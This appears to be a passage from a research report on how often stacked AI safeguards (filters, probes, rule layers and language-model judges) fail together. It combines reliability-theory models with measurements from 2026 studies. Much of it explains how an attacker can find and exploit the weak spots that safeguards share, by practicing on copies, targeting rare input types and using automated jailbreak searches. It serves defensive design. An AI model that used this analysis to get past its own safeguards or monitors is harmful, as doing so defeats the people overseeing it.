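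Forcing diversity can make joint failures more common if one method is worse. Salako shows that if method A does at least as well as method B on every input, two safeguards built by A will on average fail together no more often than one built by each. But if a pair built by A and a pair built by B would have equal joint miss rates, a mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a larger veto stack among several methods. With five safeguards and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no similarly simple rule for majority voting among three safeguards.

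### Working with types of attack

Nobody can measure θA(x) and θB(x) for every input. Littlewood and Strigini therefore group attacks into types and estimate how often each detector misses each type. Let P(i) be the share of attacks that belong to type i, and let a(i) and b(i) be the two detectors' miss rates on that type. Then

P(both miss) = Σ P(i) × [a(i)b(i) + covariance within type i]

The covariance within a type is zero if at least one of the detectors is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. If the types are chosen so that this holds, a designer can calculate the joint miss rate from tests of each detector alone, as long as those tests report results by type and not just an overall average.

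A designer who doesn't trust the within-type covariance to be zero can still use an upper bound. Two detectors can't both miss an attack more often than the better of them misses it, so

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(i) × min(a(i), b(i))

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat Σ P(i)a(i)b(i) as the lowest probability of joint failure a developer may claim. They reason that demands of one type usually pose similar problems for both designs, so the within-type covariance will tend to be positive and the actual probability will tend to be higher than the sum.

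Here is an invented pair of safeguards with complementary weak points.

| Type of demand | Share of the ordinary profile | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 49.95% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| All ordinary demands | 100% | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.0051 |

Neither safeguard works well alone, since each misses about a quarter of ordinary demands. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same demand at a rate of 0.065. The actual joint miss rate is 0.0051, about a thirteenth of that, and the covariance is −0.06. Even if the within-type covariances aren't zero, the upper bound on the joint rate is 0.0103.

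Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a real pair of safeguards with a similar pattern, protecting an older open model, Vicuna-7B. One was a filter for improbable-looking text, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The filter blocked every harmful request that carried a fixed machine-generated string, but no plainly worded ones. The probe blocked 22% of the requests with the string and 89% of the plainly worded ones. If the two safeguards failed independently, both would miss 22% of requests in an even mix of the two kinds, but the measured rates imply only 5.5%. Neither safeguard blocked any requests of a third kind, prompts that an automated search had assembled from fluent sentences.

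### Studying one safeguard, or both

Suppose someone attacking the invented pair has a copy of A to practice on and discovers that A is weak on type 1. Sending only type 1 attacks raises A's miss rate from 0.255 to 0.5, but the pair's joint miss rate is 0.005, no higher than before, because B catches 99% of these attacks.

When the safeguards shared a difficulty function, an input that had beaten one was 64 times more likely than an ordinary demand to beat the next. In this example, where the weak points differ, an input that has beaten a safeguard built like A beats one built like B only 2% of the time, compared with 25.5% for an ordinary demand, so practicing on one makes the attacker worse at beating the other.

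An attacker who finds type 3 gets past both safeguards 9% of the time, nearly 18 times the ordinary joint rate. Yet each safeguard's own miss rate rises only from 25.5% to 30%, an increase that a developer watching the two rates separately could easily overlook.

Coordination among attackers also matters in other systems. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) presents a model of industrial control software with two diverse channels, where a successful attack creates new ways for a channel to fail. Synchronized attacks on both channels could leave the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks on each.

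### Negative covariance belongs to a profile

The covariance of −0.06 is an average over ordinary demands, nearly all of which are of type 1 or 2. On type 3 alone, the covariance is zero. Suppose there is a fourth type, so blatant that each safeguard misses only 1 in 1,000 of its demands. On an even mix of types 3 and 4, the covariance is +0.022, because both safeguards do well on type 4 and badly on type 3. The safeguards are the same throughout, so whether their weak points are complementary depends on the mix of demands as well as on the safeguards. Yang's rule layer and language-model judges missed nearly independently with no attacker present, but Yang warns developers not to count on that result against attacks aimed at what both layers miss.

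For any mix of inputs, the joint miss rate is an average of θA(x)θB(x), so it can't exceed the largest value this product takes on any one input. An attacker who can send any input and knows which is worst reaches that maximum by sending only that one. The worst overlap therefore determines how well the pair holds up against this attacker, however low its average miss rate is on other mixes.

The joint miss rate on ordinary traffic barely reflects how bad that overlap is. If both safeguards missed type 3 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3, that rate would rise from 0.0051 to 0.0058, while the attacker's success rate would rise from 9% to 81%.

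The worst overlap may also lie inside a type that looks safe. B misses 1% of type 1, which could mean that every type 1 demand has a 1% chance of getting past it, or that B always misses one particular hundredth of them and catches the rest. If A is equally likely to miss any type 1 demand, the covariance within the type is zero in both cases and the ordinary joint rate is 0.005. But in the second case, an attacker who finds that hundredth always gets past B and gets past A half the time, for a joint success rate of 50%. These inputs make up 0.5% of ordinary demands, so they are five times as common as type 3, and they are much more dangerous. The upper bound of 0.01 for type 1 does not limit this attacker, because it holds only when demands within the type arrive in their usual proportions.

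So Littlewood and Strigini's formulas are reliable against an attacker who can change the mix of attack types, but not against one who can also choose among the attacks within a type. They recommended measuring detectors by type partly because attackers control the mix. They thought a finer classification than the eight categories in one test they cited might be needed, and suggested subdividing types by conditions such as network load. Finer types give an attacker less choice within each one, but a developer has to think of the right subdivisions before the attacker does.

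### What complementary safeguards still buy

Complementary safeguards are still usually better than two safeguards with the same weak points. The table compares four pairs, again on the assumption that demands within a type are equally hard.

| Pair | Both miss an ordinary demand | Both miss the pair's worst type | Share of ordinary demands in the worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built like A | 0.125 | 0.25 | 49.95% |
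| Two built like B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 49.95% |
| One of each | 0.0051 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| Two that each miss 20% of every type | 0.04 | 0.04 | No type is worse |

An attacker facing two A's needs only type 1 demands, which make up half of all ordinary demands. These get through a quarter of the time. The mixed pair cuts that success rate by almost two-thirds and requires the attacker to find a type of demand that occurs only once in a thousand.

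Finding type 3 by blind trial is hard. An attacker who tries ordinary demands on one practice safeguard of each kind, and keeps those that beat both, needs about 197 tries per survivor. Of these survivors, 98% are type 1 or 2 demands that got through by luck. Survivors get past a fresh pair only 0.65% of the time, barely more often than ordinary demands do. With two practice safeguards of each kind, the success rate rises to 2.6%, but each survivor takes about 30,000 tries. Filtering worked far better when the safeguards shared a difficulty function, where one round raised the joint miss rate by a factor of 211.

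An attacker who doesn't care which request gets through doesn't need to search for the overlap. At a joint miss rate of 0.0051, 200 ordinary tries have a 64% chance of at least one success. Complementary weak points still help, since two copies of A would let through one request in eight, but a miss rate of about 1 in 200 is still not low.

The argument from rarity also has a weakness, because a type's share of ordinary traffic shows how often people send it, not how hard it is to produce on purpose. An odd format or a little-used language may be very rare among ordinary requests but take no effort to adopt. Someone who suspects that type 3 is a weak spot and sends 20 such requests has an 85% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 10% for 20 requests of type 1. Rarity protects best when the attacker can't guess what the rare type looks like, or when putting a request into that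 form makes it useless to the attacker.

The fourth row of the table shows the risk of choosing pairs by their ordinary performance. Two safeguards that each miss 20% of every type of input fail together nearly eight times as often as the mixed pair on ordinary demands, but less than half as often against an attacker who knows the worst type. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two best individual detectors needn't make the best pair. When an attacker can choose the inputs, even the pair that performs best on ordinary demands may be the wrong one to deploy.

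The same applies to adding a third safeguard to A and B. Suppose one candidate misses 1% of types 1 and 2 but 30% of type 3, while another misses 50% of types 1 and 2 but only 5% of type 3. If the third safeguard's misses are independent of the others' within each type, the first candidate lowers the ordinary joint miss rate to 0.008% and the second lowers it to 0.25%, so the first looks more than 30 times better in ordinary testing. But an attacker who sends type 3 gets past the stack 2.7% of the time with the first candidate and 0.45% with the second. The second candidate is therefore the better addition against that attacker, though a developer would have no reason to choose it without knowing that type 3 exists.

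## Does a model built for random inputs apply when an opponent chooses them?

The formulas so far treat demands as random draws from a usage profile, even when an attacker has shaped that profile. Many people who work in security doubt that this makes sense, because attackers decide what to send and it seems odd to assign probabilities to their choices.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2004 that probability still applies when an attacker chooses the inputs, and they compared the question to an older one about software bugs. Engineers call bugs "systematic" because a program that fails on one input will fail again whenever the same conditions recur, until someone fixes it. Some people concluded that probability had no place in software reliability. But users still can't predict when the program will fail, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive next or which of them will trigger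 a bug. Similarly, a security failure can be caused deliberately and still be unpredictable to the defender. An attacker knows what the next attack will be but not whether it will work, and the owner, who may know the system better, doesn't know which attack is coming or when.

Since many attacks happen only once, the probabilities here are degrees of belief, not long-run frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini thought that past data might help predict vandalism by large crowds, as it helps predict elections, but that extrapolating to a one-off attack by a hostile government was close to impossible. They wanted design decisions to be consistent with what the designer knows, and comparisons, such as "design A is more reliable than design B", to hold over a wide range of assumptions. They did not expect precise forecasts of how many attacks would get through.

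### The moving profile

Alotaibi and Ahmed, writing in August 2026, apply these models to AI safeguards but think the analogy with accidental failure does not extend to the usage profile. The models assume that the distribution of demands is fixed, even if unknown. With safeguards, an opponent who can see what the safeguards have in common chooses the distribution, so the joint miss rate changes when the opponent's choices change. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore want every estimate to include a description of the adversary that produced it.

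Littlewood and Strigini had already granted that attackers control the mix of attacks and exploit a hole intensively once they find it. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues had gone further, writing that security would never have a fixed profile. Attackers abandon a line of attack once it seems exhausted, which makes it less likely to appear again. They also learn about the system and invent new attacks, so attacks that nobody had imagined become likely. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues still defend the use of probability, on the grounds that nature also produces inputs nobody thought of and the owner sees much the same thing in both cases. Both sides therefore accept that the profile changes, but they disagree about how much of the theory still applies.

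Littlewood and colleagues weren't sure whether an invented attack adds to the set of possible inputs or only changes how likely each one is. The second description fits better for a safeguard that reads text, because every message up to the length limit is already a possible input. But they also counted bribing staff and planting flaws during development as attacks. Neither has to reach a safeguard as an input, so a joint miss rate doesn't count them.

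There is also wider skepticism about quantifying security at all. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed work published between 1981 and 2008 and found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid. Researchers had rarely checked the methods against operational data, and had borrowed many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they held in security. In Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a blogger replied that the hypothesis Verendel attacked was too broad, since nobody can represent "health" correctly with numbers either, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured.

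Verendel's criticism applies fully to anyone who uses a model to forecast how often a deployed stack will fail. It matters less for someone who uses the same model to understand why two safeguards share weaknesses, because that use doesn't depend on accurate forecasts.

### What survives when the profile changes

For a particular pair of safeguards, the identity that gives the joint miss rate in terms of the two miss rates and φ is arithmetic, so it holds for any collection of demands, including one that an attacker picked item by item. But the miss rates and φ from one collection cannot be used to predict the joint miss rate on another.

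The Eckhardt–Lee formula averages over all the safeguards a development process might have produced, so it also requires that the input profile not depend on which ones it did produce. An opponent can break this condition. Suppose there are ten hard inputs, and each possible safeguard misses each input with probability 0.6, independently of the other inputs. An attacker who sends hard inputs at random gets past an average pair 36% of the time, as the formula predicts. A second attacker tries the inputs on the actual pair until one gets through, then sends only that one. About 99% of pairs share at least one miss, and against those pairs, every attempt succeeds once this attacker has found a shared miss. Averaged over all possible pairs, each of the ten inputs is equally common in both attackers' traffic, so the formula would give 36% for both.

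Alotaibi and Ahmed's objection therefore applies more strongly to averages over possible safeguards than to measurements of one pair. A developer can use E[wθ²] for attackers who practiced on other safeguards, but not for attackers who have adapted to the deployed ones.

They also recommend treating an estimate from a weaker adversary as an upper bound on diversity. This is sound if diversity means a lower joint miss rate, and if the stronger adversary can do everything the weaker one can and picks whatever works best. It's wrong if diversity means a low φ. In the running example, φ was 0.445 on inputs that had got past one earlier safeguard and 0.128 on inputs that had got past two, so the safeguards would look more diverse against the stronger attacker.

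### Several profiles instead of one

One repair is to replace the single profile with several, such as ordinary misuse, attacks that have beaten another company's safeguard, and attacks by a skilled red team, and to estimate the joint miss rate on each. The joint miss rate on any mixture of these profiles is the weighted average of the separate rates, so it can't fall outside their range. The covariance on a mixture can fall outside the range of the separate covariances, as it did with types 3 and 4 in the previous section.

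The developer can therefore compare some stacks without knowing the mix. If one stack has a lower joint miss rate than another on every profile in the family, it also has a lower rate on every mixture of those profiles. If each stack is better on at least one profile, the developer can calculate how much the mix would have to change to reverse which stack is better overall.

For example, the pair with complementary weak points missed 0.51% of ordinary demands and 9% of type 3 demands, while the pair with no special weakness missed 4% of all demands. If all attackers send type 3 demands, the complementary pair lets fewer harmful demands through as long as attackers send less than 41% of them. The developer only needs a reason to believe that the attackers' share is well above or well below 41%, not an exact estimate. The developer has to account for automation, because one person with a script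 can send more harmful demands than all the ordinary misusers together.

This repair fails when no mixture of the listed profiles can represent the attack. In the earlier example with easy, medium and hard inputs, suppose a developer had tested two safeguards only on ordinary demands and on inputs that had got past one earlier safeguard. The highest joint miss rate on the list would be 8.6%, but an attacker who sent only hard inputs would get past both safeguards 36% of the time.

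### The worst case

A developer can also judge a stack by its worst profile, which consists entirely of the input or type the stack handles worst. This requires knowing the joint miss rate on every type, but not how often attackers will send each one.

A developer learns very little from the worst case over individual inputs. If a stack always gives the same answer to the same input, its worst-case failure probability is 0 if it stops every demand and 1 if it misses even one. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) presents a theory of why engineers must generally assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. If that is also true of AI safeguards, nearly every stack has a worst-case failure probability of 1, and this measure can't distinguish a stack that attackers break in ten minutes from one that takes them a year.

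Taking the worst case over input types avoids this, but it misses types that nobody thought of and dangerous inputs within a type that looks safe on average.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that attackers want whatever hurts the owner most. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that an attacker's reward from a breach generally differs from the owner's loss. The stack might be weakest against a type of request that few attackers have any use for. Game theory can account for this difference. Bier and Azaiez's *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* combines it with reliability methods to look for optimal strategies, or for an equilibrium in which neither attacker nor defender would gain by changing strategy alone. This approach requires the developer to estimate what each outcome is worth to the attacker as well as how likely it is.

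### Effort to the first breach

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by how much effort an attacker must spend before a breach. They arrived at this measure by looking for a security counterpart to each term in reliability theory. A vulnerability corresponds to a fault, a breach to a failure, and the population of attackers and their behavior, together with normal use, to the usage environment.

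Security has no good counterpart to operating time, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. The attacker's effort replaces it, and covers money, time, skill and experience, including practice on an entirely different system. Effort can also describe attacks that take no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

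R(e) = P(E > e)

or the probability that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent effort e. An owner who wants the chance of a breach within a year also has to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year. Littlewood and colleagues kept the two questions apart because the second depends heavily on who is attacking.

In the simplest version, each additional unit of effort has the same chance of producing a breach, so R(e) = exp(−λe) with a constant rate λ. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for the rate to change. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later effort less productive, but they also learn from failure, which makes it more productive. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues left that to experiment.

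*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot in which thirteen computer engineering students attacked a university's network of 22 workstations over seven weeks and filed 25 reports of breaches. About two-thirds of their methods were standard ones they seemed to know already. The students disagreed about what counted as one attack, so some filed a single report for a sequence that others reported as two. Effort was also hard to define. One password-guessing program ran for about a day on all 22 machines, which took over 500 hours of computing but perhaps very little of a student's time.

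Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that attackers go through three phases, in which they learn about the system, then use standard attacks, then try to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected most successes in the middle phase, where the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the breach rate were constant. This is the best evidence here that reliability methods can describe deliberate attacks. But it covers the phase when attackers use methods they already have, and the objection about moving profiles applies mainly to the phase when they try to invent new ones.

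Effort does capture something that a miss rate leaves out. The attacker described earlier could either send about 2,450 requests straight to the deployed pair or make about 4,600 private tries and send only 12. If a visible request counts as 1 unit of effort, because it risks the attacker's account, and a private try counts as 0.01, the direct route takes about 2,450 units and the practice route about 58. If both kinds of try count equally, the direct route takes less effort. The safeguards are identical in both cases, so the effort to breach them depends on how much each kind of try burdens the attacker and on which methods the attacker knows.

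The way attackers divide their effort also matters. Littlewood and colleagues considered a model in which many small attacks are as dangerous as one large attack with the same total effort, but they called the model very naive. Using the effort figures above, a thousand people with 1 unit each can each send one ordinary request, which gives a 34% chance of at least one success. One person with 1,000 units has enough to practice first and is almost certain to succeed.

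The mean effort needed for a breach is a poor summary because some systems may never be breached. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether R(e), the probability that a system survives effort e, goes to zero as effort grows, and thought an attacker might reasonably believe that it doesn't. Suppose there is a one in five chance that two safeguards share no misses, so that no attack can get past both. R(e) for the pair then never drops below 0.2, and the mean effort is infinite, even though four in five such pairs would eventually fail. It would be more useful to report the effort at which the chance of a breach reaches, say, 10%.

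To estimate effort, a developer needs attackers who resemble the real ones, a way to measure the effort they spend, and enough breaches to fit a curve. Strong stacks are rarely breached, which is one reason Littlewood and colleagues suggested starting with systems that need only modest security. A failed search shows only that this attacker didn't succeed within that budget, and a different method may need far less effort. Of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two attack methods, one got past their strongest safeguard more often than the other while using about a thirtieth of the search budget.

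Attackers can also pass on what they have learned. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who has tried most of the possible passwords without success and could sell the list of failures to another attacker. The second attacker needs less effort, even though no breach has occurred and the owner may have noticed nothing. Once somebody publishes a method that works, other attackers only need to copy it, until the developer fixes the flaw.

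## How often do safeguards fail together when nobody is attacking them?

Most measurements of coincident failure come from ordinary software, where researchers can identify wrong outputs by comparing them with a trusted reference program. In these studies, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, several people or machines write programs from the same specification.

### Programs written to one specification

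In the best-known experiment, from 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

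The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were reliable; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, 36 times the rate expected under independence. In a two-program veto arrangement, the second program would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 54, which is useful but far less than the factor of about 1,900 expected if failures were independent.

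Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, and the second failed every time the first did. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry, not the specification.

Critics objected that students aren't professional programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives another reason for caution. The launch program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so an error in one condition is masked unless the others are false. This makes unrelated errors in two programs show up on the same inputs. Bishop thought this could raise joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, so the task may be close to a worst case. But dependence also appeared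 where there was little such masking. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, a majority vote of three still failed on average a quarter as often as a single program.

With enough programs, researchers can measure the difficulty function by recording what share of the programs fail on each input. On one fairly simple task, the function for more than six thousand programs was nearly flat, so pairs of them would have failed almost independently.

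Other tasks are much less even. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared human programs from before the era of language models with programs from 14 language models on three programming-contest tasks. In one task, about 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs. About 2.5% of the programs from commercial models failed on those inputs. How hard an input is depends heavily on who or what wrote the program.

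Almeida and colleagues then formed pairs that failed only if both programs failed, as in a veto stack. For the same task, they selected programs that individually failed, on average, once in 10,000 tests.

| Pair | Improvement over a single program |
|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times |
| Two language-model programs | 3,345 times |
| One of each | 6,342 times |
| Two programs that fail independently | 10,000 times |

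Some mixed pools had fewer joint failures than independence would predict, an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. The exact factors are less reliable than the order of the rows. At very low failure rates, a single remaining type of fault can dominate the result, and on another of the three tasks, human pairs did better than language-model pairs among the most reliable programs.

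Two other studies from 2026 are less favorable to AI-written programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding tools, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. That excess is smaller than Knight and Leveson's, but the overlap between individual programs is a more serious problem. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, so the second program in such a pair adds no protection. The main cause was a single geometric mistake. The programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

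*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. On typical inputs, 65.9% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and this rose to 71.8% on edge cases. Part of the increase may come from the edge-case suites having about twice as many tests, which makes correlation easier to detect. Majority votes among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% for votes that drew on different models.

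### Rules and language-model judges

Yang's October 2026 study is the most detailed measurement of how often AI safeguards fail together without an attacker. Its five safeguards check each action that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. One is the set of 174 pattern-matching rules described earlier. The other four are general-purpose language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labeled test actions, of which 560 were demands, meaning actions the safeguards should have blocked.

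A layer can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a human. A referral is hard to score because its value depends on whether a human is there to act on it. Yang therefore reports each result twice, once counting both blocks and referrals as catches and once counting only blocks.

Under the lenient scoring, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the demands. If they failed independently, both would miss the same 1.1% of demands. They actually missed the same 5.2%, or 29 of the 560, so when one missed a demand, the other missed it about half the time. Pairing Opus with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of demands, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

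To compare stacks whose layers differ in quality, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each as good as the stack's typical layer, that would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Two independent layers have a joint miss rate of g², so n = 2. For Haiku and Opus, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly as much protection as a third of an independent layer.

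If two layers have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same demands, n = 1. When the rates differ, the lowest possible n is somewhat higher, because the pair can't miss more demands than the better layer misses alone. The table gives this minimum alongside the results, which use the strict scoring.

| Stack | Demands that every layer missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
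| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| All three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Across all possible pairs, two judges amounted to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one judge amounted to 1.9 to 2.1. Four judges together missed 19 demands, while the rules with any single judge missed 7 to 14.

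Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections of test actions. Each pairing of this judge with another counted as about 1.3 layers, the same as two Claude models. On this evidence, a developer who wants forced diversity would do better to change the kind of safeguard than the supplier.

These results held up when the judges changed. In a rerun that held the model versions fixed, the Sonnet judge missed 21 demands under the lenient scoring, compared with 95 for the newer version in the main experiment. Yet pairs of judges were still equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with a judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.2. The model version and testing conditions seem to affect individual miss rates much more than they affect the pattern of shared misses.

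The data show no detectable dependence between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but they don't rule out a fair amount of it. Seven joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true joint-miss rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also tested whether any association between the rules and each judge was small enough to ignore, and no pair passed after correction for multiple testing.

The results also depend on how referrals are scored. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 demands to a human, far more than any other layer. When referrals counted as catches, it missed 1.4% of demands and looked like the best judge by a wide margin. Under the strict scoring, which counts referrals as misses, it missed 9.8%, much like the other judges. A company with no one to handle referrals would get the 9.8% miss rate.

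### What an extra layer catches

A safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang extended the rules with a pack written for cloud systems, which lowered their miss rate under the strict scoring from 13.9% to 11.1%. To test whether the new rules added to what the judges caught, Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the demands that all three missed but the rules caught. Summed over the four sets, the original and extended rules caught the same 86.

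On the collection where the pack had most of its effect, all four judges had already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. In the earlier example, removing every miss on easy inputs had similarly little effect on joint failure. By contrast, a fourth judge caught 22 of the demands that the other three had missed, and a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught 9 of them, even though it missed 86% of demands on its own.

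The cloud pack also shows a weakness in the layer count. On that collection, the count for the rules and Opus fell from 2.05 to 1.88 after the improvement, even though the pair missed exactly as many demands as before. It fell because the rules now missed fewer demands on their own, so the pair would be expected to miss fewer together if their failures were independent. A developer trying to maximize the count would have rejected a harmless improvement. The count measures how close the layers are to independence, so a stack can score well and still miss many demands.

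### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, safeguards are independent draws, so difficulty explains all of their excess joint failure. But language models train on overlapping text, so they are not independent, and two judges could share a blind spot that other kinds of safeguard lack. Yang tried to separate the effect of shared blind spots from that of difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang grouped demands by how many of the other layers had missed them, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint failure the grouping could explain.

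The share explained by difficulty ranged from 32%, when difficulty was measured using the rules as well as the other two judges and scoring was lenient, to 62%, when only the two judges were used and scoring was strict. Including the rules weakens the measure because what they miss is a poor guide to what judges find hard. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share, and warns against treating the unexplained part as proof of a shared blind spot.

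That caution is right because the measure of difficulty is coarse. It sorts the 560 demands into three groups, according to whether neither, one or both of the other two judges missed them. Demands within a group can still differ a good deal in difficulty, and those differences may explain the remaining correlation.

Pairs of judges were less likely to both miss an action when its command was disguised, for example by encoding, than when it was plain. This gives no support to the suspicion that disguised commands fool several judges at once. The comparison is weak, because only 65 of the demands concealed a command in this way, with at most three joint misses per pair. Also, nobody had adjusted the disguises until they worked.

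### A new subject is enough to change the result

The collection on which the rules missed 52.9% of demands contains 87 demands involving cloud systems, databases and similar infrastructure, a subject the rules did not target.

The effect on joint misses depended on the partner. Under the strict scoring, the rules and GPT-5.5 both missed 7 of the 87 demands in the new area but only 3 of the other 473. That is 8.0% compared with 0.6%, a thirteenfold increase with no attacker involved. Yet the pair's layer count in the new area was 1.96, about what independence would give. The two safeguards failed together more often mainly because one of them had become weak, and a developer who watched only their correlation would have had no warning. (With Opus as the partner, only one demand in the new area got past both.)

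The rules and judges were no longer nearly independent on a harder set of test cases. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code that another research team had collected. Under the strict scoring, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The pairs of rules and judge were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Under the lenient scoring, shared difficulty accounted for most of their excess joint misses. The favorable result for rules and judges therefore depends partly on the test cases, as expected when the covariance depends on the usage profile.

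Nobody was looking for weak spots when these results were collected. Yang warns that they "bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint miss set," since someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and word it to influence the judges.

### Classifiers with separately labeled data

None of these studies measured two classifiers whose harm labels came from separate teams. In Yang's stack, the rules are handwritten and the judges are general-purpose models, all working from one set of instructions. There is therefore no direct figure for how often separately labeled safeguards fail together, with or without an attacker.

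The nearest comparison is with Knight and Leveson's students, who also worked separately from the same document. Their results suggest that much of the overlap would remain even with separate labeling, because some mistakes come from the task and not from the person doing it. The DeepSeek result also supports this. That judge came from a different company, and presumably different people rated its outputs during training, but it still shared many misses with the other judges.

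We can't assume that the figure from either comparison holds for other safeguards. Yang's judges all received the same prompt, which may have led them to miss the same things. Classifiers trained on a few thousand examples could make more accidental errors, which separate labeling would help with. But they could also share gaps in their training data, because if both teams label the same requests, neither classifier is trained on the types of request missing from that collection.

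A fairly small experiment could settle whether two classifiers are less likely to miss the same requests when separate teams label their training data. In one pair of classifiers, each would be trained on a different team's labels. In a second pair, both would be trained on one team's labels and differ only in the random elements of training. Both pairs would use the same requests and the same kind of model, so the difference in their joint miss rates would show the effect of using a second labeling team. The second pair is needed because two training runs on identical labels also produce somewhat different classifiers.

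### Test cases are not live traffic

People wrote or generated every input in these experiments, so the joint miss rates are averages over a mix the experimenters chose. Yang's 5.2% for Haiku and Opus is the share of 560 test cases that both judges missed. It estimates the rate in ordinary use only if harmful actions there resemble the test cases and come in similar proportions.

The proportions of different kinds of cases can alone change the overall miss rate substantially. Infrastructure cases make up 16% of Yang's demands, and with that mix the rules miss 13.4% overall. If infrastructure cases were half of a company's harmful actions, and the miss rates within each collection stayed the same, the rules would miss about 30%. A developer who knows the real proportions can make this correction, but it doesn't account for differences between test cases and real actions on the same subject.

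Case selection probably biases the 5.2% figure in both directions. For the infrastructure collection, a human annotator checked the labels of 224 candidate actions, and Yang discarded the 31 on which the annotator disagreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes ambiguous cases, where separately built safeguards are especially likely to fail together. But people who write test cases may include more difficult ones than ordinary misuse does. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 5.2% could be too high or too low for live traffic.

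A test of this size also provides little information about rare inputs. If the demands that cause most joint misses make up 1 in 1,000 of all demands, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 560 has a 57% chance of containing none of them. In the oldest of Yang's three collections, no demand got past both the rules and a judge, but that collection has only 129 demands. Even if the true joint miss rate were 2%, a sample that small would contain no joint misses about one time in fourteen.

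## What happened when layered safeguards were measured under attack?

Yang found only one earlier study that measured how often layered AI defenses fail together, and it included an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed published the study in August 2026 and revised it in November. They tested seven safeguards on older open models, first one at a time and then in stacks, using automated searches for wording that would get the models to answer harmful requests.

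### The experiment

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set of 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on a similar subject. Alotaibi and Ahmed call each harmful request a behavior, which is broader than an input because the same harmful thing can be asked for in many ways.

Two models answered the requests. Vicuna-7B has only weak training to refuse harmful requests, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses readily. Both are small and several generations old.

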